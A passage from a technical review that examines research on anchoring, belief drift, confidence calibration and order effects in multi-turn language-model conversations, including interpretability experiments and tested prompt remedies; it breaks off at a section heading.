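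where C is the conversation, I is a possible reading of what the user wants and R is the reply. The first factor on the right is the model's ability to do the task once it has understood it. The second is its ability to work out the user's intent, and Liu and colleagues believe that this is what fails.

Their remedy is a "mediator", a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for another model to answer. Across four tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged more than 90% with full instructions, 48.5% in sharded conversations and 72.6% with the mediator. GPT-4o-mini averaged 86.9%, 53.6% and 73.9% in the same three conditions.

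This recovery does not show that misread intent was the cause. The mediator is instructed to collect details only from the user and ignore the AI's replies, so the second model gets a clearer request and also avoids exposure to the earlier replies. Either change could help. Giving the model the joined list of shards, with no attempt to infer intent, may work even better. GPT-4o-mini averaged 84.4 on the same four tasks with that list in the experiment by Laban and colleagues. The comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues put the shards in a more logical order and left out a few problems.

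Liu and colleagues also argue that scaling or training alone cannot fix the problem because users leave out vital details. In these tests, however, the user has supplied every detail by the end. Liu and colleagues cite a constant loss of about 60% across models as evidence of a structural limit, but in the original results models kept roughly 60% of their performance.

Training has also closed much of the gap. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss from sharding. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep a short running memory, and these models beat ordinary ones even when both received the full history. The models may only have learned the habits of a simulated user, who is more predictable than real people. Still, these results make it unlikely that the gap comes from a limit that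 training cannot overcome.

The experiments with deleted replies fit a narrower version of the intent explanation, in which the model misreads the request because its earlier answer is still in the conversation and the user seemed to accept it. Deleting that answer adds no information about what the user wants, but it removes the apparent approval. On this view, the two explanations largely describe the same failure. To separate them, researchers could keep the replies and have the user say that none of the earlier answers is settled. If performance recovered fully, the apparent approval would be the more likely cause; otherwise, the earlier text would seem to influence the model even without it.

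### Do models fall short of their own single-turn answers when nothing is missing?

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations of up to eight requests on related topics. The last request makes complete sense by itself, so missing details can't explain a worse answer. The model answers that request once within the conversation and once in a fresh one, and GPT-4.1 judges which answer is better. A score below 50% means the model usually does worse in the conversation.

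| Model | Share of comparisons won by the multi-turn answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36.5% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

Comparing each model's multi-turn answers with its own single-turn answers reveals weaknesses in conversation that good overall performance can mask. When Graf and colleagues compared multi-turn answers with a fixed reference, GPT-5 Chat did slightly better than GPT-5.2, but it fell further below its own single-turn standard. In all three families with two sizes in the table, the larger model also had the lower score.

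The last request is complete and the conversation contains no earlier attempt at it, so a misread request or a premature answer cannot easily explain these results. The replies in the history also came from GPT-4, so most of the models were not continuing their own text. The drop may partly reflect style. This comparison did not correct for length, so if a model writes more briefly in the middle of a conversation, the judge may prefer its longer single-turn answer.

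### What can success rates reveal about anchoring?

A success rate does not show how far an answer moved or in which direction. In the snowball problem, answers of 3, 4.2 and 50 hours all score zero, although only the first two suggest that the original "three hours" had any influence. The video study has the same limit because the researchers scored answers only as right or wrong, even though two of its five tasks ask for times.

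Success rates can also miss the influence of earlier turns, since a model that repeats a correct first answer gets full marks. Li and colleagues observed reversals in opposite directions, which partly cancel out in their average gain.

Maths problems also differ from judgements in that the model can recalculate the answer from scratch once it has all the facts, and discard the old one. It can't calculate the probability of an interest rate cut this way, so an earlier estimate might have more influence on that judgement, but none of these experiments tested this.

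The sharded maths problems could test directly for anchoring if researchers recorded the numbers the models gave. They could plant "three hours" in some copies of the snowball conversation and "eight hours" in others, reveal the melting in the next message and compare the final answers. If both groups averaged five hours, the planted number would have had no effect on the average. If they averaged four and seven hours, the five-hour difference between the planted answers would have produced a three-hour difference between the final ones, an anchoring index of 0.6.

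## Do stated beliefs and confidence drift over a long conversation?

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same moral, safety and political questions before and after a long conversation to measure how far their judgements moved. They use "belief" to mean the position a model states or the action it takes, and make no claim about what goes on inside the model.

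Their best-known result is that GPT-5 switched sides in its stated beliefs on 54.7% of the questions after ten rounds of discussion. The percentage doesn't measure how far its opinions moved.

### What counts as a shift?

In each experiment, the model answered a question, held a discussion or read something, and then answered the same question again with all of that text in its input. To measure its position, the researchers had the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement, rate its agreement from 0 to 100, or act on a related task while another model judged which side the action supported.

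The discussions covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries, with three runs of each. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists perform with loudspeakers and projections even though some permits were missing. In a debate, two models from different families tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to persuade the other using a set technique, such as presenting facts.

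| Model | Changed sides after debate | Change in 0–100 rating after debate | Changed sides after fact-based persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 29.2 | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 18.0 | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 19.1 | 27.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 13.4 | 24.4% |

The ratings are the more relevant evidence for numerical judgements. A change counts as positive if the rating moved from its starting side of 50 towards the other side, so some noise looks like movement. Suppose a model's ratings of one dilemma scatter around 50 with an SD of 6. A first rating of 56 will probably be followed by a lower one, and a first rating of 44 by a higher one. Both changes count as positive, so the average change would be about 4.8 points even if the discussion had no influence. Ratings that stay well away from 50 do not have this problem. Such noise could produce GPT-5's 29-point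 change only if its ratings had an SD of about 37.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Geng and colleagues did not repeat the questions without any text in between, so they don't know how often the models would have changed sides by chance. A model with no preference would change sides half the time.

The choice of questions makes this worse, because the researchers picked ones on which the two models in a pair disagreed. Sometimes two models disagree only because one happened to give an unusual answer, and that model will tend to return to its usual answer when asked again.

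In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng writes that statistical tests suggest the shifts are systematic rather than noise. But the tests in the paper's appendix, which concern reading, compare the share of changed answers with zero. Random changes alone would make that share greater than zero, because it can't be negative.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. In the reading experiment, six models answered 51 political survey questions, such as whether they supported stricter gun control, before and after reading up to 80,000 words of a text. Seven of the 14 texts leaned conservative and seven progressive. The models' stated positions generally moved toward the politics of the text they had read. Random changes would have cancelled out, and input length alone can't explain movements in opposite directions.

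This experiment produced the study's other well-known figure, a 27.2% shift for Grok 4. The abstract attributes the shift to reading texts from the opposing position, but 27.2% is the average over all 14 texts. The next table uses the results for individual texts to give separate averages for opposing texts and the rest.

| Model | Changed sides after conservative texts | Changed sides after progressive texts | Rating change after conservative texts | Rating change after progressive texts |
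|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 5.6% | 6.1 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5% | 9.3% | 13.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.4% | 10.6% | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4 | 34.2% | 20.2% | 37.4 | −0.2 |

Conservative texts had more effect, probably because the models started out progressive on most questions and had more room to move in the conservative direction. The rating changes after progressive texts are harder to interpret. If the measure is the same as in the debates, the average change could be near zero even when a progressive text strengthens some progressive answers and weakens some conservative ones.

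The conservative texts were only in Grok 4's input and did not change its parameters, although AIhub's article describes the model as having been "trained" on them.

Geng and colleagues also tested which sentences mattered, using ten of the survey topics and three of the conservative texts. Grok 4 changed sides in 90% of cases after reading the full text, and in 83% to 90% when the researchers blanked out the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to the topic. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But Grok 4 also changed sides in 77% of cases when it read only the ten most closely related sentences. Either the related sentences or the rest of the text was enough to produce most of the effect, as one would expect from a book that repeats its argument many times.

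### Do the models also act differently?

For the reading experiment, the researchers built small tasks with simulated tools. In one, the model worked at a border checkpoint and could list applicants, inspect their papers, and approve or deny entry. It denied entry to a French business traveller whose documents were missing, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, classified this as support for stricter immigration controls. Someone who favours open immigration might also enforce the document rule, so a different decision on a second attempt need not reflect a change in belief.

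Some of the changes in behaviour look like variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed on a similar share of topics, 23% to 33%, after each of the 14 texts, which ranged from Machiavelli to Marx. But Grok 4's choices changed on 10% to 70% of topics, with the highest rates after conservative books, which random variation can't easily explain.

When GPT-5 researched the same books on the web instead of reading them at length, it changed 1.7% of its stated positions but 9.9% of its actions. Geng and colleagues treat such gaps as a partial mismatch between belief and behaviour, but the same gap would appear if the measure of behaviour were noisier than the measure of belief.

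### Why do arguments move a model further than earlier verdicts?

The shifts after debate look far larger than those in AMEL. In AMEL, a run of earlier verdicts moved the probability of an answer by a few points, and 50 turns had no more effect than 5. Part of the difference comes from how the shifts were measured, because on contested questions a small change in probability can reverse the most likely answer.

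The conversations also differ in how much new evidence each turn adds. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 50% and then reads an argument that multiplies the odds by 1.5, raising the probability to 60%. Reading the same argument ten times should leave it at 60%, but ten independent arguments of equal strength would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise the probability to 98%. A verdict on one piece of code contains almost no information about the next piece, so the fiftieth verdict adds little, whereas an opponent in a debate can make a new point in every round.

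On this account, a large shift after a debate may be a reasonable response to good arguments. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark of how models' opinions change over time, includes tests to distinguish revising a belief on evidence from drifting under conversational pressure. The debates don't separate the two, because an opponent who offers arguments also applies pressure.

Even arguments seem to lose force as a conversation continues. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, the stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while their actions continued to change. The persuading model may have run out of new points. Later changes may also have been missed, because a choice between two statements doesn't show whether a new position is becoming firmer.

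When models read conservative texts, more of their answers changed as the length grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, but with progressive texts, changes mostly appeared early or not at all. The researchers compared only two texts of each kind, which they chose because those texts had already produced visible changes.

*Drift No More?* (2025) found levelling off with a different measure. It compared the token probabilities of a test model and a reference model at each turn of the same conversation. The gap between them tended to settle at a stable level. Drift and immediate saturation may therefore differ mainly in how soon the conversation stops adding anything new.

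### Does a model become more confident by elaborating on its own answer?

In a debate, new arguments come from someone else. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when most of the new text comes from the model itself. The study compared three conditions:

- a question asked once in a fresh conversation;
- the same question followed by four requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?";
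- the same question asked five times in separate fresh conversations.

In the second condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.029), compared with only 0.004 over the fresh repetitions. GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 0.007 in the second condition and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.001, but chance could explain both increases. Harshavardhan had predicted that confidence would rise in this condition, as choice-supportive bias would also suggest.

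Each model answered only five factual, five technical and five open-ended questions in the long conversations. Claude's confidence hardly changed on the factual and technical questions, but fell by 9.4 percentage points on the open-ended ones, from about 87% to 78%. If the factual and technical questions contributed little to the published average and spread, those figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 15 points for the open-ended decline. The decline was therefore fairly consistent across the five questions, but so few questions are weak evidence about open-ended questions in general.

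It is also unclear how Harshavardhan measured confidence at the start and the end. The paper says the figures came from the follow-up "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", but that question doesn't ask for a number and appeared only once in each conversation, at a random position. It could also lower the model's confidence by prompting it to look for weaknesses in its answer.

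Elaborating on an open question can lower confidence by bringing up good reasons for doubt. The fall in confidence is not evidence of self-anchoring, which would have to show up in the slope when final confidence is regressed on initial confidence.

### Why does calibration improve between unconnected conversations?

The study's other measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right, the gap is 0.20. Harshavardhan reports these errors for the five turns of a conversation and for the five fresh repetitions:

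| Model and condition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, one conversation | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude, fresh repetitions | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Gemini, one conversation | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini, fresh repetitions | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, one conversation | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
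| GPT-5.2, fresh repetitions | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

A model carries nothing from one fresh conversation to the next, so the order of the fresh repetitions should not matter. The drop from 0.327 to 0.005 across them almost certainly comes from the way the study collected or scored the answers. Harshavardhan instead interprets it as a natural improvement that self-anchoring prevents.

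The open-ended questions are a likely source, because they have no single correct answer but the study still scored each reply as right or wrong. Suppose Gemini answered the other ten questions correctly with full confidence, and the study marked all five open-ended answers wrong at 98% confidence. The error would be 5 × 0.98 / 15 ≈ 0.327, the reported starting value. If the study then marked the same five answers right, the error would fall to 5 × 0.02 / 15 ≈ 0.007. Such a change in scoring would be enough to explain the result, though this calculation doesn't prove that it happened.

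The long conversations show a similar oddity. Harshavardhan describes Gemini's error there as flat at about 0.333, but the error drops at the second and fourth turns for all three models. The procedure probably causes this zigzag, since three models from different companies are otherwise unlikely to share it.

The statistical tests add to the doubt. The abstract gives a t value of 0.38 for Gemini's change in confidence, while the main text gives 1.47. Harshavardhan also reports F-tests, which compare averages between groups, as evidence that calibration error varied across turns. For Claude the paper gives F(4, 56) = 22.77, where the numbers in brackets fit a comparison of five turns on 15 questions. The effect size η², the share of variance that the groups explain, should then be

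4 × 22.77 / (4 × 22.77 + 56) ≈ 0.62

The reported value of 0.791 is the result for F(2, 12), which has the degrees of freedom for comparing three groups of five questions. The other two models' figures also fit F(2, 12), so the tests apparently compared the three question types rather than the five turns.

### Does one model give the same estimate of itself in different interviews?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports the model's estimates, from two kinds of interview, of the probability that it is a moral patient, meaning an entity whose interests matter morally. In automated interviews of several turns, its estimates averaged 41%. In three manual interviews, where the researchers also gave it internal documents, technical papers and a draft of the report, its estimates ranged from 15% to 35%.

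Anthropic suggests that the model may have anchored on the answers of an earlier model, Mythos 5, because it had seen that model's system card. Mythos 5's average estimate was 24%, near the middle of the lower range. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi also interprets the difference as anchoring and warns that the setting of such a discussion strongly affects what a model says about itself. But the documents also contained facts and arguments, which could have given the model good reason to make a lower estimate. Three interviews are also a small sample, especially without a figure for how much the automated estimates varied.

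Anthropic tested the interviewer's influence more directly. Claude Opus 5 rated its feelings about its circumstances from 1 (highly negative) to 7 (highly positive), while some interviewers led it in a positive direction and others in a negative one. The two sets of ratings differed by an average of 0.58 points, about a tenth of the scale's length and one of the smallest differences among the models compared. This difference reflects pressure from the interviewer more than the influence of the model's earlier answers. Anthropic again found highly consistent ratings in automated interviews with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, but ratings that agree closely across similar interviews can still depend on the kind of interview.

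## What happens inside the model when an earlier answer steers a later one?

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates that state in a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the state of a later one, and a feed-forward network then transforms each state separately. Attention uses many heads in parallel, each of which weights the earlier tokens in its own way. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score for each possible next token.

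An earlier "30%" can affect a later answer only if attention carries information from it to later tokens. Researchers trace this information with activation patching. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an internal state from the first run into the second, and let the remaining layers run. If the second run's answer changes to match the first's, the copied state carried the information that made the answers differ.

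A header in the model's input gives each message's role. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes how this header sets an internal mark that labels text as the model's own. Such a mark might help explain why Gemma 3 12B kept an answer more often when the prompt attributed it to Gemma than when it attributed it to another model.

### How does one yes/no answer affect the next?

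Armstrong applied activation patching to 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Six questions about each of 120 topics, paired in both orders, gave 3,600 question pairs. For each pair, Armstrong fixed the model's first answer to "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in the other. The coupling is the resulting difference in the log-odds of the model answering "yes" to the second question.

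Suppose a model is asked "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess physically demanding?" In this invented example, the log-odds for the second question are −0.5 if the first answer was "Yes" and −2.0 if it was "No", which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 12%. The coupling is the difference between the log-odds, −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

Suppose we run the "No" conversation but replace the first answer's internal state at layer 10 with the one from the "Yes" conversation. If the log-odds rise from −2.0 to −0.8, the patch has reproduced 80% of the coupling (1.2 of 1.5).

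Patching before the first layer reproduces the whole effect, because it amounts to swapping the word. Patching the same token in later layers reproduces a smaller share of it, because the tokens that follow already contain its information. In the Qwen models, the share stayed near 100% until 35% to 65% of the way through the layers, then fell steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall 15% to 30% of the way through and declined gradually.

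In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the coupling was negative for more than half of the pairs, meaning that a first "yes" made a second "yes" less likely. Some of this is consistent reasoning, since answering that a tomato is a fruit is a reason to answer that it is not a vegetable.

The first answer changed the probability of "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the small Qwen3-0.6B. But a large coupling doesn't always change the answer. In about two thirds of the pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked it alone. A fall in log-odds from 6.0 to 4.5 only lowers a probability from 99.8% to 98.9%.

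### Does the effect depend on a single direction?

Subtracting the first answer's state in the "No" conversation from its state in the "Yes" conversation gives a direction in the space of possible states, which Armstrong calls the question's commitment direction. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more positive their coupling tended to be, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Similarity in the questions' text and in the model's states before answering didn't fully explain this, because correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained after Armstrong controlled for both.

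Armstrong then averaged the directions of many questions to get one shared direction for each model. Armstrong removed it by replacing the part of every token's state along this direction with a fixed average value, across a range of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model. In the chess example, 1.5 would shrink to about 0.26 or less. Removing a random direction instead left 75% to 106% of the coupling in the instruction-tuned models.

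The coupling clearly depends on this direction, but it is less clear that the direction stores a commitment, because the removal also affected the tokens of the second question, where the model forms its next answer. When Armstrong removed the direction only from the first answer, in a single layer, 16% to 88% of the coupling remained, partly because the information had already reached later tokens.

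The direction also carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. Removing it reversed 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers and 34% of Qwen3-4B's even when the questions were asked alone. That tendency can't explain the result in most models, since 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned ones kept at least 90% of their standalone answers after the removal. But Armstrong always placed the earlier "Yes" in the model's own reply, so calling the direction "commitment" would require another comparison, with the same "Yes" placed in the user's message or attributed to another AI.

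Removing the direction from every token can impair a model's general performance. Armstrong measured this partly by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Perplexity rose by at most 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but in Gemma-2-27B it rose 15-fold, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 23 percentage points.

Most of this damage came from changing the first token of the input. In many models this token is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of attention whatever its content. When Armstrong left it unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and the removal worked about as well as before. Armstrong did not test the edited models on tasks that require consistency between answers, where removing the coupling might do harm.

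### Do the same components produce the effect in every model?

Armstrong also ranked the attention heads by their contribution and patched the top ten. These ten heads accounted for all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models. In the two largest models, with 70 to 73 billion parameters, they accounted for only 28% to 40%, which means that the coupling involved many more heads.

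Training matters too, as the table shows for models with both base and instruction-tuned versions. For the last column, Armstrong added a fixed step in the "yes" direction to the first answer's state and counted the questions where this made a second "yes" less likely. A share above 100% means that the remaining heads had the opposite effect.

| Model | Coupling carried by top ten heads | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that moved the opposite way |
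|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 124% | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 106% | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 41% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 134% | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 69% | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, later instruction-tuned release | 124% | 12% | 96% |

Changing the system prompt reversed the effect in the later Qwen3-4B release. The coupling was positive in 12% of pairs under a prompt to answer as an adult taking a survey, and in 81% under a prompt to be a helpful assistant. The ten heads that carried the coupling under the survey prompt had the opposite effect under the assistant prompt. In the other five models Armstrong tested this way, the heads' contributions were similar under both prompts. A measurement of self-anchoring under one system prompt may therefore have the wrong sign for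 another.

Armstrong always asked the second question immediately after the first answer. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined conversations over several turns in which a value is given and later replaced, as when someone moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. Four turns after the update, four of the eight models tested depended more on the first mention of the old value than on the first mention of the new one. The other four showed no clear difference.

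Masking the old mention reduced the log-probability of the old value, relative to the new one, by 4.7 to 11.6. Even the smallest reduction means that the ratio of the old value's probability to the new one's fell more than a hundredfold. The ratio could fall this much even if the models were already unlikely to answer with the old value, because without the original mention they may be barely able to produce it at all.

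### Where does a supplied number take effect?

Huang and colleagues looked for the effect of supplied numbers inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten SynAnchors questions on which anchoring had occurred. They ran each question normally, then again with noise added to the key words and numbers. They then repeated the run with the same noise, each time restoring one internal state to its value in the normal run, and measured how much closer this brought the model's answer probabilities to those of the normal run.

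Restoring the state of the anchor, or of the words "higher" and "lower" in the question, helped only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow. But as in Armstrong's experiment, restoring a token's state has no effect once later tokens have picked up its information. The result shows roughly when information about the number moves to other tokens, and it could still influence the answer from there in later layers.

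Restoring the model's own reply to the comparison, "Higher" or "Lower", made almost no difference. This is only weak evidence that the supplied number matters more than whether the model answered above or below it, because the noise had also hidden the number, and "Lower" means little without the 2,500 it refers to. Changing only the reply, with the number intact, would be a better test.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* used a larger set of 100 questions, each with nine possible answers and an irrelevant slot machine number. The control prompts had a string of Xs in place of the number. To measure the anchor's pull, the researchers used

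m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor

where the scores are the model's raw token scores. A fall in m means that the anchor has become more competitive. They then estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to this fall. The most important connections form what researchers call a circuit.

The models used largely the same circuits for low and high anchors. Within each model, the top 5% of connections for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors overlapped by 66% to 71%. A circuit found with one kind of anchor also worked almost as well for the other. This may partly reflect an ordinary ability to match a number in the prompt with an answer option, since the anchor was always one of the nine options. Repeating the test with a relevant number would show whether the circuit is specific to anchoring.

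Base and instruction-tuned versions also shared about two thirds of their top connections, but their circuits were less interchangeable. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base Qwen2.5-7B accounted for 92% of the change in m. The connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version accounted for only 29% when used in the base model. The measure m is also weak for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama model, where its correlation with the shift in the average answer was only 0.18.

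The important connections from the first answer to later tokens occurred between about layers 4 and 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and between about layers 15 and 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The earlier start in Llama matches Armstrong's results for yes/no answers. The early effect that Huang and colleagues found may therefore be typical of Llama and not of language models in general.

### What does attributing the answer to the anchor add?

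Valencia-Clavijo measured the anchor's contribution from outside the model, by deleting parts of the prompt. The prompt had four parts: an opening scene, a comparison, the final question and the anchor. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight combinations. The anchor's contribution to a reply, known as its Banzhaf value, is the average change in the reply's log-probability when the anchor is added to each combination:

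contribution = ⅛ Σ [log P(reply | other parts, anchor) − log P(reply | other parts)]

In the six small models, this contribution often did not match the change in the estimates. For example, GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after the high anchor than after the low one, but the average contribution was lower after the high anchor.

Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 replies from "0%" to "100%", which helps explain the disagreement. If the high anchor doubled the probability of every reply, the average contribution would rise by 0.69, but the estimate would stay the same once the probabilities were rescaled to add up to one. The average shows whether the anchor makes percentages more likely in general, but anchoring depends on which percentages it favours, which the individual contributions could show. Valencia-Clavijo also points out that the method does not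 identify the internal mechanism.

### Does one-directional processing make order effects unavoidable?

Attention in these models runs in one direction, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that this makes three biases mathematically unavoidable: anchoring, order effects and primacy, which is extra weight on early information. They assume that

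1. attention weights are never negative, and at least one token gives some weight to an earlier one;
2. no token gives any weight to a later one;
3. the output depends on both the content and the position of the tokens.

The paper's first theorem states that, for at least one input, reversing the order changes the probability of at least one answer. The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion. The theorem does not specify the direction or minimum size of the change, so it is consistent with a model favouring either the earliest or the latest information.

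The case for primacy rests on the total attention that each token receives from itself and later tokens. With four tokens, one layer and evenly spread attention, the first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 and the last receives 0.25. But an earlier token does not always have a higher total under Wu and colleagues' first two assumptions, as they claim it does. For example, if the first two of three tokens each attend only to themselves and the third attends only to the second, the totals are 1, 2 and 0. The proof does not cover cases where later tokens give more weight to recent tokens than to old ones.

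A high total doesn't guarantee influence either, because the answer comes from the final token's state. In a single layer with even attention, the final token gives every token the same weight. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), the early advantage appears when there are several such layers. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the input and H is the number of layers, the token's influence is proportional to

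(ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!

This formula gives the first tenth of the input 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two and 60% with three. It leaves out the residual connections that pass each token's state directly to the next layer, and it assumes that attention is spread evenly, which isn't true of trained models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves that the weight on early tokens grows with depth under a looser condition, roughly that later tokens attend to later positions than earlier tokens do. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that common methods of encoding the distance between tokens partly offset the advantage of early tokens.

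Wu and colleagues claim in their second theorem that an answer must always contain some information about an anchor that came before the question. Their assumptions don't guarantee this, because the model may not use the anchor when processing later tokens, or its later layers may cancel the anchor's effect. They also estimate the minimum at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical model, which is impossible in their own experiment. Each question had only two possible anchors, so an answer could contain at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats about which one was used. Their estimate, which they describe as a rough order of magnitude, is more than four times that maximum.

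The third theorem concerns the number of model calls needed to remove order effects by averaging the answers over every possible order of the evidence. Two pieces of evidence require two calls, and ten require 3,628,800. The theorem applies only to this method. Sorting the evidence alphabetically before sending it to the model would make the answer independent of the user's order with one call, although an item's place in the sorted list could still affect the answer.

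Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, placing the anchor in one of eight sentences. The average results closely followed a curve in which the anchor's effect declines from the first sentence to the last. All of these models are several generations old, so the experiment has little bearing on current ones. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 instead gave more weight to the last passage in the criminal cases, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly less weight to strong evidence when it came first.

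Training appears to strongly influence which positions matter. In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch to recall lists of 64 words. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while models that had to recall only the last few words favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks remembered both ends better than the middle.

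One-directional processing still mattered. A simpler one-directional network also favoured the beginning, but T5, which processes its input in both directions, did not, though it differs from the others in other ways too. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention sinks in their models, the preference for the beginning disappeared. One-directional processing therefore makes some order effects likely, but it doesn't determine their size or direction.

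### Do these findings apply to numerical estimates from the largest models?

Armstrong's experiment gives the most detailed account of how a model's own answer influences its next one, but every answer was "yes" or "no". A single direction can separate two answers, but it may not be enough to represent an earlier estimate that could be any of a hundred percentages. GPT-4.1's behaviour as a judge suggests that earlier numbers may also influence a model through more than one process, since it sometimes responded to the value of an earlier score and sometimes only to its presence.

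Researchers could test this by inserting earlier estimates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and comparing the resulting internal states. Armstrong's account would extend to numbers if the states lay in order along one direction and removing that direction brought the slope of the second estimate on the first close to zero. If each number had its own direction, the model might be copying specific tokens.

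Armstrong inserted the first answers instead of letting the models generate them, and switched off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen3 models. A model that reasons before giving a number produces many more tokens, which could carry the influence of an earlier answer or dilute it.

The internal analyses of supplied numbers are closer in subject, but they covered only models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the circuit study had the models choose from listed options. The largest current models are much bigger, and outside researchers can't patch the closed ones because they can't access the internal states. The findings about specific heads and layers are the least likely to carry over, since the heads and layers involved already differ between model families, training stages and even system prompts.

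## Which precautions reduce the effect?

Armstrong weakened the influence of an earlier answer by removing a direction from a model's internal states. Users of closed models can't do that, but they can change the prompt, let the model reason longer, or change how they collect and combine its answers.

### Telling the model to ignore the number

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 and other models biased hints and tried four remedies: asking the model to reason step by step, to think about principles, to ignore the hint, and to reflect on its answer. None removed the effect, though some of the hints were expert opinions, which can deserve some weight.

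Huang and colleagues used their SynAnchors questions to try other remedies on two small models. The table shows the share of questions on which each model was anchored.

| Remedy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Advice to think carefully | 36.8% | 43.0% |
| Helpful background knowledge | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| An extra turn to refine the answer | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| Further training on unbiased conversations | 33.3% | 37.0% |
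| Setting a standard first, then rethinking the answer | 24.7% | 40.8% |

Each figure covers at most 100 questions, so a difference of two or three points means little. Only the last remedy helped Llama much. It cut the share of anchored questions from 38% to 19% in the comparison test, but the share rose from 29% to 33% in the mention test. For Qwen, the share fell from 43% to 35% in the comparison test and rose from 35% to 50% in the mention test. Noise counts towards the mention test's threshold, so these increases may come from more variable answers rather than a stronger anchoring effect.

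An instruction to ignore something can also push a model too far the other way. Jhang asked models how likely an everyday outcome was. In a separate call, the prompt revealed that the outcome had happened and told the model to ignore this and predict from the situation alone. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the outcome a lower average probability than when they didn't know it had happened. Without the instruction to ignore the outcome, Claude's estimate was 3.9 points higher. Jhang warns that the wording of the retrospective question could also have lowered the estimates. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1 acted as a judge, a warning protected its choice of category but not its score.

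### Reasoning for longer and restating the anchor

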